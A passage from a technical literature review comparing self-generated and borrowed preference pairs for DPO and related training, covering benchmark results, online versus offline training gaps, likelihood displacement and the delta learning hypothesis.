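| Starting model | Before | After self-generated pairs | After UltraFeedback pairs |
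|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 34.0 | 27.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 8.1 | 13.7 | 20.8 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 33.3 | 23.8 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through RLHF, gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr, which had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own responses. After one round on UltraFeedback, however, Zephyr gained much more from its own responses. It reached 33.3% when trained on UltraFeedback first and self-generated pairs second, but only 22.2% in the opposite order. Self-generated pairs lowered the scores of the three weakest models.

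Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, a model has learned little about what the judge prefers and needs varied examples. In the second, it already produces good responses and gains most from high-quality ones. To identify the stage, they have the judge compare the model's responses with UltraFeedback's on 2,000 prompts, then train on whichever source wins more often. The check takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of training. They tested this rule on five models, each before preference training, after a round of self-generated pairs and after a round of UltraFeedback. By a count of their results, the rule picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases.

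The rule compares two sets of responses using one judge, and Sun and colleagues accept that another dataset or judge could put the same model in the other stage. One of their runs suggests that models don't always learn more from the responses the judge rates higher. They trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers GPT-4 Turbo preferred to UltraFeedback's chosen answers 59% of the time. In the first round, Llama's pairs added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. Sun and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's larger gain to the variety of its responses, which came from many models. In the second round, Llama's pairs added 8.6 points and UltraFeedback's added 3.0, which fits the judge's preference better, but Zephyr's own pairs added the most, at 12.5.

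The pattern mostly held when SLiC replaced DPO. The exception was that Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when a round of training on self-generated pairs followed a round on UltraFeedback.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, used one much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write the borrowed pairs. Each source supplied five responses per prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. They first trained a version of Mistral-7B that had little training beyond supervised fine-tuning. It did far better on AlpacaEval after training on Qwen's responses than on its own. Zephyr is also a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, so the two studies agree about lightly trained models of this family. They agree less about the reason, because Qwen wrote all the borrowed pairs in *InCo-DPO*, so a variety of authors cannot be what made them useful.

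Models that had already had thorough post-training instead did slightly better with self-generated pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.1% on AlpacaEval with its own responses and 46.9% with Qwen's. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, it scored 35.2% with its own and 35.1% with Qwen's. Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, scored 68.4% with its own responses and 65.8% with Qwen's on AlpacaEval, and 56.8% and 54.6% on Arena-Hard. The smaller Gemma-2-2B scored about 50% on AlpacaEval with either source.

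For Gemma-2-9B, the choice among outside models mattered more than whether the responses came from Qwen or from Gemma itself. Training on responses from Llama 3.3 70B gave a score of 65.9%, about the same as with Qwen's, while responses from Athene-70B gave 57.2%. A developer who tested only Athene would have concluded that using another model's responses lowers the score by 11 points.

Both studies trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same prompts and tested it on the same benchmark. Training on its own responses gave a higher score than training on responses from other sources, by 6.3 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment and by 1.2 in Wang and colleagues'. The scores from training on its own responses were 34.0% and 48.1%, respectively. Wang and colleagues drew five responses per prompt where Sun and colleagues drew two, and used a different reward model and different training settings.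 Together these choices changed the score by 14 points, more than the change of source did in either study.

Wang and colleagues also combined the two sources by having Qwen write the first two to eight tokens of a response and the policy finish it. These responses earn higher rewards than those the policy writes alone, and they are nearly as probable under the policy. Llama-3 trained on them scored 50.6% on AlpacaEval and Gemma-2-9B scored 71.9%, both higher than with responses from either source alone. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own method but took the settings for the self-generated runs from earlier work.

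### Right answers and open-ended requests

An average over AlpacaEval's 805 requests can hide opposite effects on different types of request, so Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, split the benchmark by type. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B on UltraFeedback responses and on the models' own responses. A reward model with 27 billion parameters labeled both sets.

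Overall benchmark scores were almost the same for both sources. Llama scored 27.3% with self-generated pairs and 27.9% with UltraFeedback, while Tulu scored 15.2% and 14.2%. With self-generated pairs, Llama scored 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found that longer answers did not explain the difference.

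They conclude that a model's own responses help most where an answer is objectively right or wrong, and that responses from other sources help where people want different things. The first claim fits the mathematics results from Yan and colleagues, but the second rests on smaller gaps and few prompts. If a category held 100 prompts and each counted as a win or a loss, a score near 30% would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gaps for creative writing and recommendations.

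Li and Khashabi also combined the two sources, taking half the pairs from each and keeping the total number the same. The mixture beat either source alone for both models. It did so again when the prompts and borrowed responses came from HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset.

| Model and prompts | Self-generated | Borrowed | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 27.3 | 27.9 | 29.4 |
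| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 29.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 15.2 | 14.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 21.1 |

Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points over the pure sources. That figure matches the results for Tulu only, and the same calculation for Llama gives about 3.0. Mixing the sources in equal shares worked better than the other proportions they tried. The mixture also beat HyPO, Song and colleagues' method, which adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. With Llama and UltraFeedback, HyPO scored 27.9%, no better than plain DPO on pairs from other models.

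Mixing datasets helped here, but mixing sources within each pair was harmful in some of the mathematics experiments. A mixed dataset can still contain pairs whose responses both come from the same source, and in those pairs the source can't be used to predict which response the judge preferred.

Li and Khashabi then tested whether the mixture works simply by adding variety. They made Llama's own responses more varied in two ways. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the AlpacaEval score from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking instead for answers unlike those the model had already given lowered it to 21.4%, below the 24.4% that the model had scored before any of this training. The extra variety consisted largely of worse answers. The quality of the UltraFeedback pairs mattered too. When they kept only the 40% with the highest rewards and mixed them with an equal amount of self-generated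 data, the result improved further.

### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in almost everything besides the question they address, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Study | Models trained | Borrowed responses | Judge of training pairs | Test | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Fixed datasets | Language model, for online pairs | Human raters | Policy, with fresh labels |
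| Zhang and colleagues | EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B | Reward model, 8B | EuroEval | Self-generated, by a small margin |
| Yan and colleagues | Baichuan2, 13B and 33B | Worked solutions and a 7B Qwen model | GPT-4 with the solutions | Mathematics, graded by GPT-4 | Self-generated; nearly a tie at 33B |
| Sun and colleagues | Five models, 1.5B to 8B | UltraFeedback's pool of models | PairRM, 0.4B | AlpacaEval | Depends on the model |
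| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma-2, mostly 7B to 9B | Mainly Qwen2.5-72B | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard | Borrowed for Mistral, self-generated for Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B |
| Li and Khashabi | Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu 3 8B | UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 | Reward model, 27B | AlpacaEval and eight other benchmarks | A mixture |

Pairs drawn from other models' responses did best when the model being trained was weak and the other models were much stronger or more varied. Models that had already been through thorough preference training usually did better with their own responses. In the DPO runs scored on AlpacaEval, results for these models ranged from a 0.6-point advantage for other models' pairs to an advantage of more than ten points for self-generated pairs.

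The largest model of known size has 33 billion parameters and most have fewer than 10 billion, so the results may not carry over to the far larger models that companies now deploy. A much stronger outside model was easy to find for Mistral-7B, but there may be none for a frontier model, and any borrowed responses would then come from models that are no better. Li and Khashabi also warn that they could try only some of the possible training settings, and a gap of one or two points might disappear under others.

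Automatic judges are a further weakness, because changing the judge can change the result. Zhang and colleagues compared aya-3B on open-ended requests before and after training on its own responses. With a Qwen model as judge, the trained version won 55.5% of the comparisons in English and 61.0% in Danish. With a Mistral model as judge, it won 47.4% in English and 49.3% in Danish, so training appeared to make it slightly worse.

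Such judges are known to favor longer answers, and training tends to exploit this bias. In Sun and colleagues' best run with Zephyr, the average answer length tripled during training. AlpacaEval's length correction is meant to remove this advantage, but it does not adjust for other features of style. Wang and colleagues give an example of a reward model favoring a doubtful change. The policy on its own declined a prompt's request for a specific event, but when Qwen supplied the opening words "A few years ago", the policy described one in detail. Its reward rose, although ArmoRM could not check whether the event had happened.

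Benchmarks of average quality also reveal little about rare failures. A model that gave a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000 would have about a 92% chance of completing AlpacaEval without giving one, and a single such answer would change the win rate by at most about an eighth of a point. Wang and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback, which supplied training prompts for three of these studies, covers helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following but not safety. Only Guo and colleagues included a harmlessness task, and they too measured it by how often one model's answers beat another's.

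## Experiments on why the source matters

Self-generated pairs are more probable under the policy than pairs from other sources, cover different responses, and may be of higher or lower quality. Comparing a dataset of each kind can't show which of these differences matters, so researchers have varied them one at a time.

### Stale, narrow and low-quality data

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked why online training beats offline training when both start from the same labeled pairs. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons, treated its choices as correct, and used it to relabel four public datasets. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. In the online runs, they fitted a second preference model, also with 770 million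 parameters, to the same pairs and used it to label fresh samples from the policy. Both used the IPO loss. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness.

An online run samples responses from a series of policies, so it might outperform offline training just because it covers more responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the same pairs were put in random order, the new policy did little better overall than an ordinary offline policy. A dataset of chat conversations was probably an exception, since the shuffled pairs came close to matching online training there. On the other tasks, light shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only once the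 order was thoroughly mixed. This means that slightly stale pairs are still useful, but pairs from a much earlier or later policy are much less so.

Low-quality responses did not explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a policy that had finished online training, then trained the original starting model on them offline. The responses were far better than those in the public datasets, but the starting model barely improved. In theory, offline training should produce a better policy than the one that generated the data. The researchers suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the data include every possible response, while a well-trained policy produces only a narrow range.

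Two further datasets suggest that at least one response in each pair has to be close to what the model in training would write. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from a policy 800 steps into online training worked about as well as the original data. Pairing the 800-step policy with the 4,000-step policy worked worse, even though these responses also differed widely in quality. The original datasets met the condition because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses in every pair. Their ordinary offline runs therefore began with little distribution shift, and much of the disadvantage probably came from the shift that built up during training.

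### The loss function and the size of the model

DPO and IPO both lower the probability of rejected responses. To test whether this causes the gap between offline and online training, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training still did better, except on the chat data. With imitation, however, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training itself. Coverage therefore explains more of the gap, and the order of the data matters less, when the loss only imitates better responses than when it also pushes down rejected ones.

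The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would eventually close, and the largest of these policies is small by current standards.

They also checked whether offline policies write worse because they are worse at telling good responses from bad. On the original pairs, offline policies identified the preferred response 60% to 70% of the time, and online policies did so less than half the time. Among the offline runs, accuracy had almost no relation to how well the policy wrote. A policy can therefore become good at the classification task in the loss without becoming much better at writing.

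### How far the model has to move

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the value of fresh samples depends on how likely the starting policy is to produce the best responses. They began with a bandit problem in which each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reward was known exactly, so errors by a judge could not affect the result. In one version the best responses were improbable under the starting policy, and in the other they were common. With the total number of samples fixed, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches rarely. The advantage was much greater when the best responses were improbable.

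Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in language models rewarded for the length of their responses. When shorter was always better, fresh samples made PPO learn faster. When the best length was 203, the average in the dataset, fresh samples made almost no difference. Their advantage was larger again in a third version, where 95% of responses in the preference data had been cut to short lengths that the starting model seldom produced. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model also did better with fresh samples when an artificial judge of general preferences replaced length as the measure.

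A policy can improve gradually on these tasks, because a slightly shorter response is slightly better. Some other tasks don't allow this. The lightly trained models in the earlier comparisons may have gained more from pairs that other sources produced because those pairs contained good responses that the models would have taken too long to find by sampling.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses helped under similar conditions. Tajwar and colleagues compared offline DPO with supervised training on the chosen responses alone. DPO did much better when the model had to move toward short responses, and the two methods did equally well when the best length was the average one. On-policy DPO, which also uses fresh samples, worked best. In the tasks that rewarded short responses, it learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and reached shorter responses.

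### Mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues attribute both benefits to these methods being mode-seeking, meaning they concentrate probability on a few good responses that the policy already produces fairly often. Supervised training is mode-covering, meaning it pushes up the probability of every good response.

Their analysis uses a model with one freely adjustable score for each response. Let p be a response's current probability and q its probability under the ideal policy. Apart from the learning rate and a constant that is the same for all responses, one training step changes the score by

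- q − p for supervised training, which minimizes the forward KL divergence, an average over the ideal policy's responses
- p × [ln(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q)] for reinforcement learning, which minimizes the reverse KL divergence, an average over the current policy's responses

The table applies these formulas to three responses.

| Response | Current probability | Ideal probability | Supervised change | Reinforcement learning change |
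|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and fairly common | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 | +0.44 |
| Good but rare | 0.02 | 0.45 | +0.43 | +0.09 |
| Bad and common | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.68 | −0.53 |

Supervised training most increases the probability of the rare good response. Reinforcement learning increases the probability of the common response almost five times as much as that of the rare one, though both are equally good. Both methods reach the ideal policy given enough steps, but developers usually stop well before that. By then, reinforcement learning, which is mode-seeking, may already have produced a policy that reliably answers well. Tajwar and colleagues show that DPO has a related effect when it lowers a response's probability, since most of the freed probability goes to whatever response is currently most likely.

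The formulas also show why neither method does much about harmful responses that are already rare. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 0.00001 and should have a thousandth of that. In the example above, reinforcement learning would change its score by about −0.00006 and supervised training by about −0.00001. In a real model, the scores are not independent, so training on similar responses can still help.

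### A simple judge as a guide

Swamy and colleagues proved that online and offline training have the same optimum under ideal conditions, which left the gap between them in practice unexplained. To look for its cause, they trained Pythia models to summarize forum posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post, had a reward model rank them, and paired the best with the worst. The reward model started from the same point and was trained on the same human preference data as offline DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

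| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

One pass of online DPO beat two passes of offline DPO, so extra training steps do not explain online DPO's advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates by only about half a point, so the advantage also does not seem to come from more samples making the best policy easier to find.

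Another possibility was that reward models benefit more than policies do from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned model wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair. Online DPO still added 8.4 points when it followed offline DPO. But when both methods started from the fine-tuned model, offline DPO scored 56.8% and online DPO 58.8%, a gap of 2 points, compared with 6.4 for the original pairs. Self-generated pairs may have removed most of offline DPO's disadvantage, but the labels had also changed, and GPT-4o now both labeled the pairs and evaluated the results.

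Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that recognizing a good summary is easier than writing one. They argue that a separate reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data. The online stage then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. In support, they found that reward models predicted held-out human choices better than policies trained on the same pairs did. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the policy's best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy.

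If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first limited summaries to two words. Adding online DPO after offline DPO then raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In a second test, they rewarded summaries for sharing words, in order, with a human summary that the model could not see. Online DPO did not improve the score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352.

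Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. And a hidden human summary is hard to predict from the post, so the judge may have provided little useful training signal. Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to refute their explanation. Their explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited preference data. In an earlier version of the paper, they trained on different fractions of the dataset and the gap stayed between 10 and 12 points, which they take as a sign that the full dataset is still much too small.

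### Why a chosen response can become less probable

The DPO loss allows the chosen response to lose probability, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement. One cause is what Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes down a response that is already improbable:

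1. The model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities.
2. A training step that pushes down a rejected token lowers its score in proportion to one minus its probability. The same step raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.
3. If the rejected token is very improbable, its score falls by almost the full amount, but this frees hardly any probability.
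4. The most probable token's score rises most. Because the total is fixed, the favorite gains at the expense of the others, and these can include the chosen token.

The table shows one large step of this kind in two cases, leaving out DPO's upward push on the chosen token.

| Token | Improbable rejected token: before | After | Probable rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.1% | 0.02% | 70% | 59% |
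| Chosen | 20% | 14% | 20% | 28% |
| Model's favorite, if different | 70% | 80% | – | – |
| All others | 9.9% | 6% | 10% | 13% |

In the first case, the chosen token loses almost a third of its probability to a token that neither response contains. In the second, the rejected token is the model's most likely token, so lowering its probability frees a lot for other tokens, and the chosen token gets part of it.

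DPO also pushes the chosen token up. If both tokens came at the same point in the text and the model could set every score independently, this push would cancel the changes to all the other tokens' scores, and the chosen token would always become more probable. But the two responses soon diverge, and the pushes then act at different points. Fine-tuning has often made the chosen tokens probable already, which weakens the upward push, while improbable rejected tokens receive the downward push at nearly full strength. The same parameters produce both responses, so the squeeze can spread to the chosen one. DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly, which limits the damage, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as input, finds that this is often not enough when the rejected response is obviously bad.

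### Displacement between similar responses

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with a single prompt and one-token responses. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and used DPO to train them to prefer one answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

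A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places its answers on a line, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2, and calculates each answer's score by multiplying its position by a number h. At h = −1, the probabilities are 73% for "Never", 27% for "No" and 0.5% for "Yes". Raising h is the only way to make "No" more probable relative to "Never". At h = +1, "No" is 2.7 times as probable as "Never", but its probability has fallen to 2% and that of "Yes" has risen to 98%. Real models represent tokens with thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same. Training moves the model along the difference between the two responses, and if the two are very similar, that difference may point toward a third response.

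For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations. To compute it, they summed the token representations in each response, took the overlap between the chosen and rejected sums, and subtracted the overlap of the chosen sum with itself. They trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs grouped by score. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters that differed between the two responses did not predict displacement.

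This fits what Tajwar and colleagues saw in two of their DPO runs. The probability of chosen responses fell when a small Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general requests. It rose when Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, where the two responses in a pair often came from models of different ability. Both the model and the dataset differed between the runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity.

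Self-generated pairs weaken one cause of displacement and strengthen the other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which develops the squeezing analysis further, argues that on-policy rejected responses reduce squeezing because the model already finds them probable. For pairs from other sources, it proposes fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO starts to lower their probability. But two samples from one model are often alike, which makes the other kind of displacement more likely. In Razin and colleagues' refusal training, self-generated pairs caused displacement, while pairs from other models did not.

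### Near misses

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible wrong answers (near misses) improve a model more than obviously wrong ones. During one critical phase of training, when the learning curve jumped sharply, each additional negative example could raise accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one.

A model's own errors are near misses in the sense that the model gave them enough probability to generate them. Yan and colleagues' mathematics results are consistent with this. When Baichuan2 wrote the chosen responses, its own errors worked better as rejected responses than the weak Qwen model's errors did, though differences in style may have contributed.

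An error that the model is likely to make can still be far from correct. A weak model may be confidently wrong from the first line of a proof, while a stronger one makes a single slip near the end. The single slip is more informative about what to correct, but it leaves the two responses almost identical, and Razin and colleagues found the most displacement in such pairs. A useful pair probably needs a rejected response that the model might have written and a clear difference on the point being taught. Sampling from the model helps with the first requirement but does not guarantee the second.

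### Where the explanations conflict

Distribution shift has the most direct experimental support, since Tang and colleagues changed only the order of the pairs. Fresh samples add no new human judgments, as Swamy and colleagues point out, but the shuffling experiment shows that information is not all that matters. The shuffled pairs included every response from the online run, labeled by the small judge. If the judge's simple rule were the main benefit, a policy trained on those labels should have gained most of it, but on most tasks it did not. A simple judge may still make good labels easier to learn, and the timing of the samples may determine how well the policy can use them.

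Coverage still explains much of the gap when the loss only imitates good responses, and on the chat data it does so even with IPO. On-policy samples also don't always have an advantage. Tajwar and colleagues found almost none when the model already wrote the kind of response that the reward favored.

Work from 2026 focuses on fixing the downward push on rejected responses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where errors grow fastest as training pushes rejected responses down. It reduces the effect with an optimizer that favors flatter regions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) instead weakens the push. Removing it altogether might hurt the final result. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model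 Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO loss and finds that, on requests unlike the training data, the downward push hurts the final result early in training but helps it later.

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) tested whether the source of the text matters, without using preference pairs. Nie deliberately damaged a small Qwen3 model by overtraining it on arithmetic problems, then used it as a teacher. A student model began each answer itself, and the teacher supplied a short continuation for the student to learn from. The student scored 46.6% on arithmetic, compared with the teacher's 42.0%, and also did better on two tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. Training on the student's own text was not sufficient, because the student's arithmetic score fell to 4% when the teacher supplied only its probabilities for the next token. A model given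 gentle supervised training on a fixed dataset and a student that learned from that model both scored 51.2% on arithmetic, the best result in the study.

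## What published training recipes use

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new human comparisons and updated their models on them roughly every week. According to *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), Meta trained Llama 3.1 in several rounds, using outputs from the previous round's model and extensive human feedback. Later developers have often moved away from using the model's own responses, though some have returned to the practice.

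Developers' reports are observational evidence. A developer who changes the source of the responses usually changes the prompts, the judge and the training settings in the same release, and developers seldom report failed runs.

### Tulu 3

Tulu 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published the data and code along with the models. Lambert and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, fine-tuned it, ran DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They built most of the preference pairs in three steps:

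1. They selected prompts, some from the fine-tuning data and some new.
2. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones, and each wrote a response. For some prompts they paired a response from the fine-tuned Tulu model with one from the pool.
3. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one.

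Lambert and colleagues use the label "on-policy" for pairs that include a Tulu response, but these are mixed pairs. This subset has 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the 271,409 used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

An experiment with the Tulu model kept the prompts the same and compared three preference datasets: one written entirely by other models, one in which every pair included a response from Tulu, and a mix of the two. Including Tulu's own responses led to a higher average benchmark score than using only other models' responses. The experiment had no dataset in which Tulu wrote both responses in each pair, so it supports adding the model's own responses to those of other models but doesn't test fully self-generated pairs.

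Lambert and colleagues also tried online DPO, with a trained reward model as judge. It brought little or no improvement on one mathematics benchmark and lowered the score on another, and they dropped it after limited experiments. They also tried rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and a judge keeps the best, but the gains were too small to justify the computation. They suspected that the judges were the problem, since publicly available models were poor at picking the best response.

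### Learning from the difference within a pair

The Tulu 3 recipe relies on strong models to write the responses and a strong model to judge them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used neither. They kept Tulu 3's prompts and fine-tuned starting model, but had one small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. They treated the larger model's response as better without judging the pair, even when that response was worse.

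| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best of these pairs matched training on the original data over 11 benchmarks, although the model that wrote the chosen responses was no better overall than the model being trained. GPT-4o rated those chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for Tulu 3's chosen responses.

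In a toy experiment, a small Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average. DPO had taught the model to use more headings, and because the loss set no limit on how many, the model went far past anything in the data.

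Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space and is more accurate the closer it is to the true direction. Suppose the better teacher's cosine with the true direction is 0.3 and the worse teacher's is 0.1. Both teachers are poor, but subtracting the worse from the better leaves a component of 0.2 in the true direction, which can help even a student whose own cosine is 0.8. The rest of the difference is error, but in many dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the student's own error, so it does little harm if training stops in time.

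Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The score after DPO rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings made the model being trained worse. Both took chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model, with rejected responses from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion one. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses all became less probable during training, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does the most damage when both responses are much better than what the model being trained can write itself, because training then makes good behavior less likely.

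One of their tests did use the model's own responses. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the score to 63.2. The gain is small, but it came even though no chosen response was better than what the model could already produce.

### Olmo 3

Ai2 used the method for its next generation of models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model already fine-tuned on more than two million examples. Fine-tuning it further on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. When they instead used DPO, with the same responses as the chosen ones and responses from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9,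 although instruction following fell by 4.5 points. They conjecture that further fine-tuning failed because the Qwen3 32B responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from.

For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, they compared several kinds of pair directly.

| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 |
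| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models as writers, newer GPT model as judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

Using better models to write the responses and a better judge to rate them did not improve scores on its own. Ettinger and colleagues explain that nearly all the newer models wrote good responses, so the two responses in a pair hardly differed. Scores improved once they deliberately made the rejected response worse. About two thirds of the final gain, from 57.6 to 60.4, comes from a single reasoning benchmark.

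These results are good evidence that the contrast between paired responses matters, but weaker evidence that their source doesn't, because Ettinger and colleagues did not compare any of these datasets with pairs from Olmo 3 itself. Two samples from one model are often as alike as the newer judged pairs were, but pairing the best of many samples with the worst would increase the contrast without using responses from other models.

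### What else the difference teaches

Two models of different sizes differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a feature of style gives away when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If the first shows the feature with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

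½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, the presence or absence of bullet points predicts a response's label 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs doesn't change that. When the responses come from a pool of models, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so such cues partly cancel. They cancel completely only if the feature is unrelated to quality. Two samples from one model come from the same distribution, so any such cue in a self-generated pair has to come from the judge or the selection method.

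In their experiments, the cue seems to have mattered. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which came from many models and a judge, and had pairs of models rewrite all the responses. Training on the original data raised the average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the rewritten data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on data rewritten by a single pair than on the original data.

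This conflicts with the results from Geng and colleagues and from Olmo 3, and the reason isn't clear. Curci and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the pair that worked for Olmo 3, but not the Qwen 2.5 pair that matched Tulu 3. Their main student was much smaller. The original data may also have suited that student better, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes Ai2 as having built it on-policy for OLMo 2 1B. That can't explain the results for the six other models, because all the data was off-policy for them.

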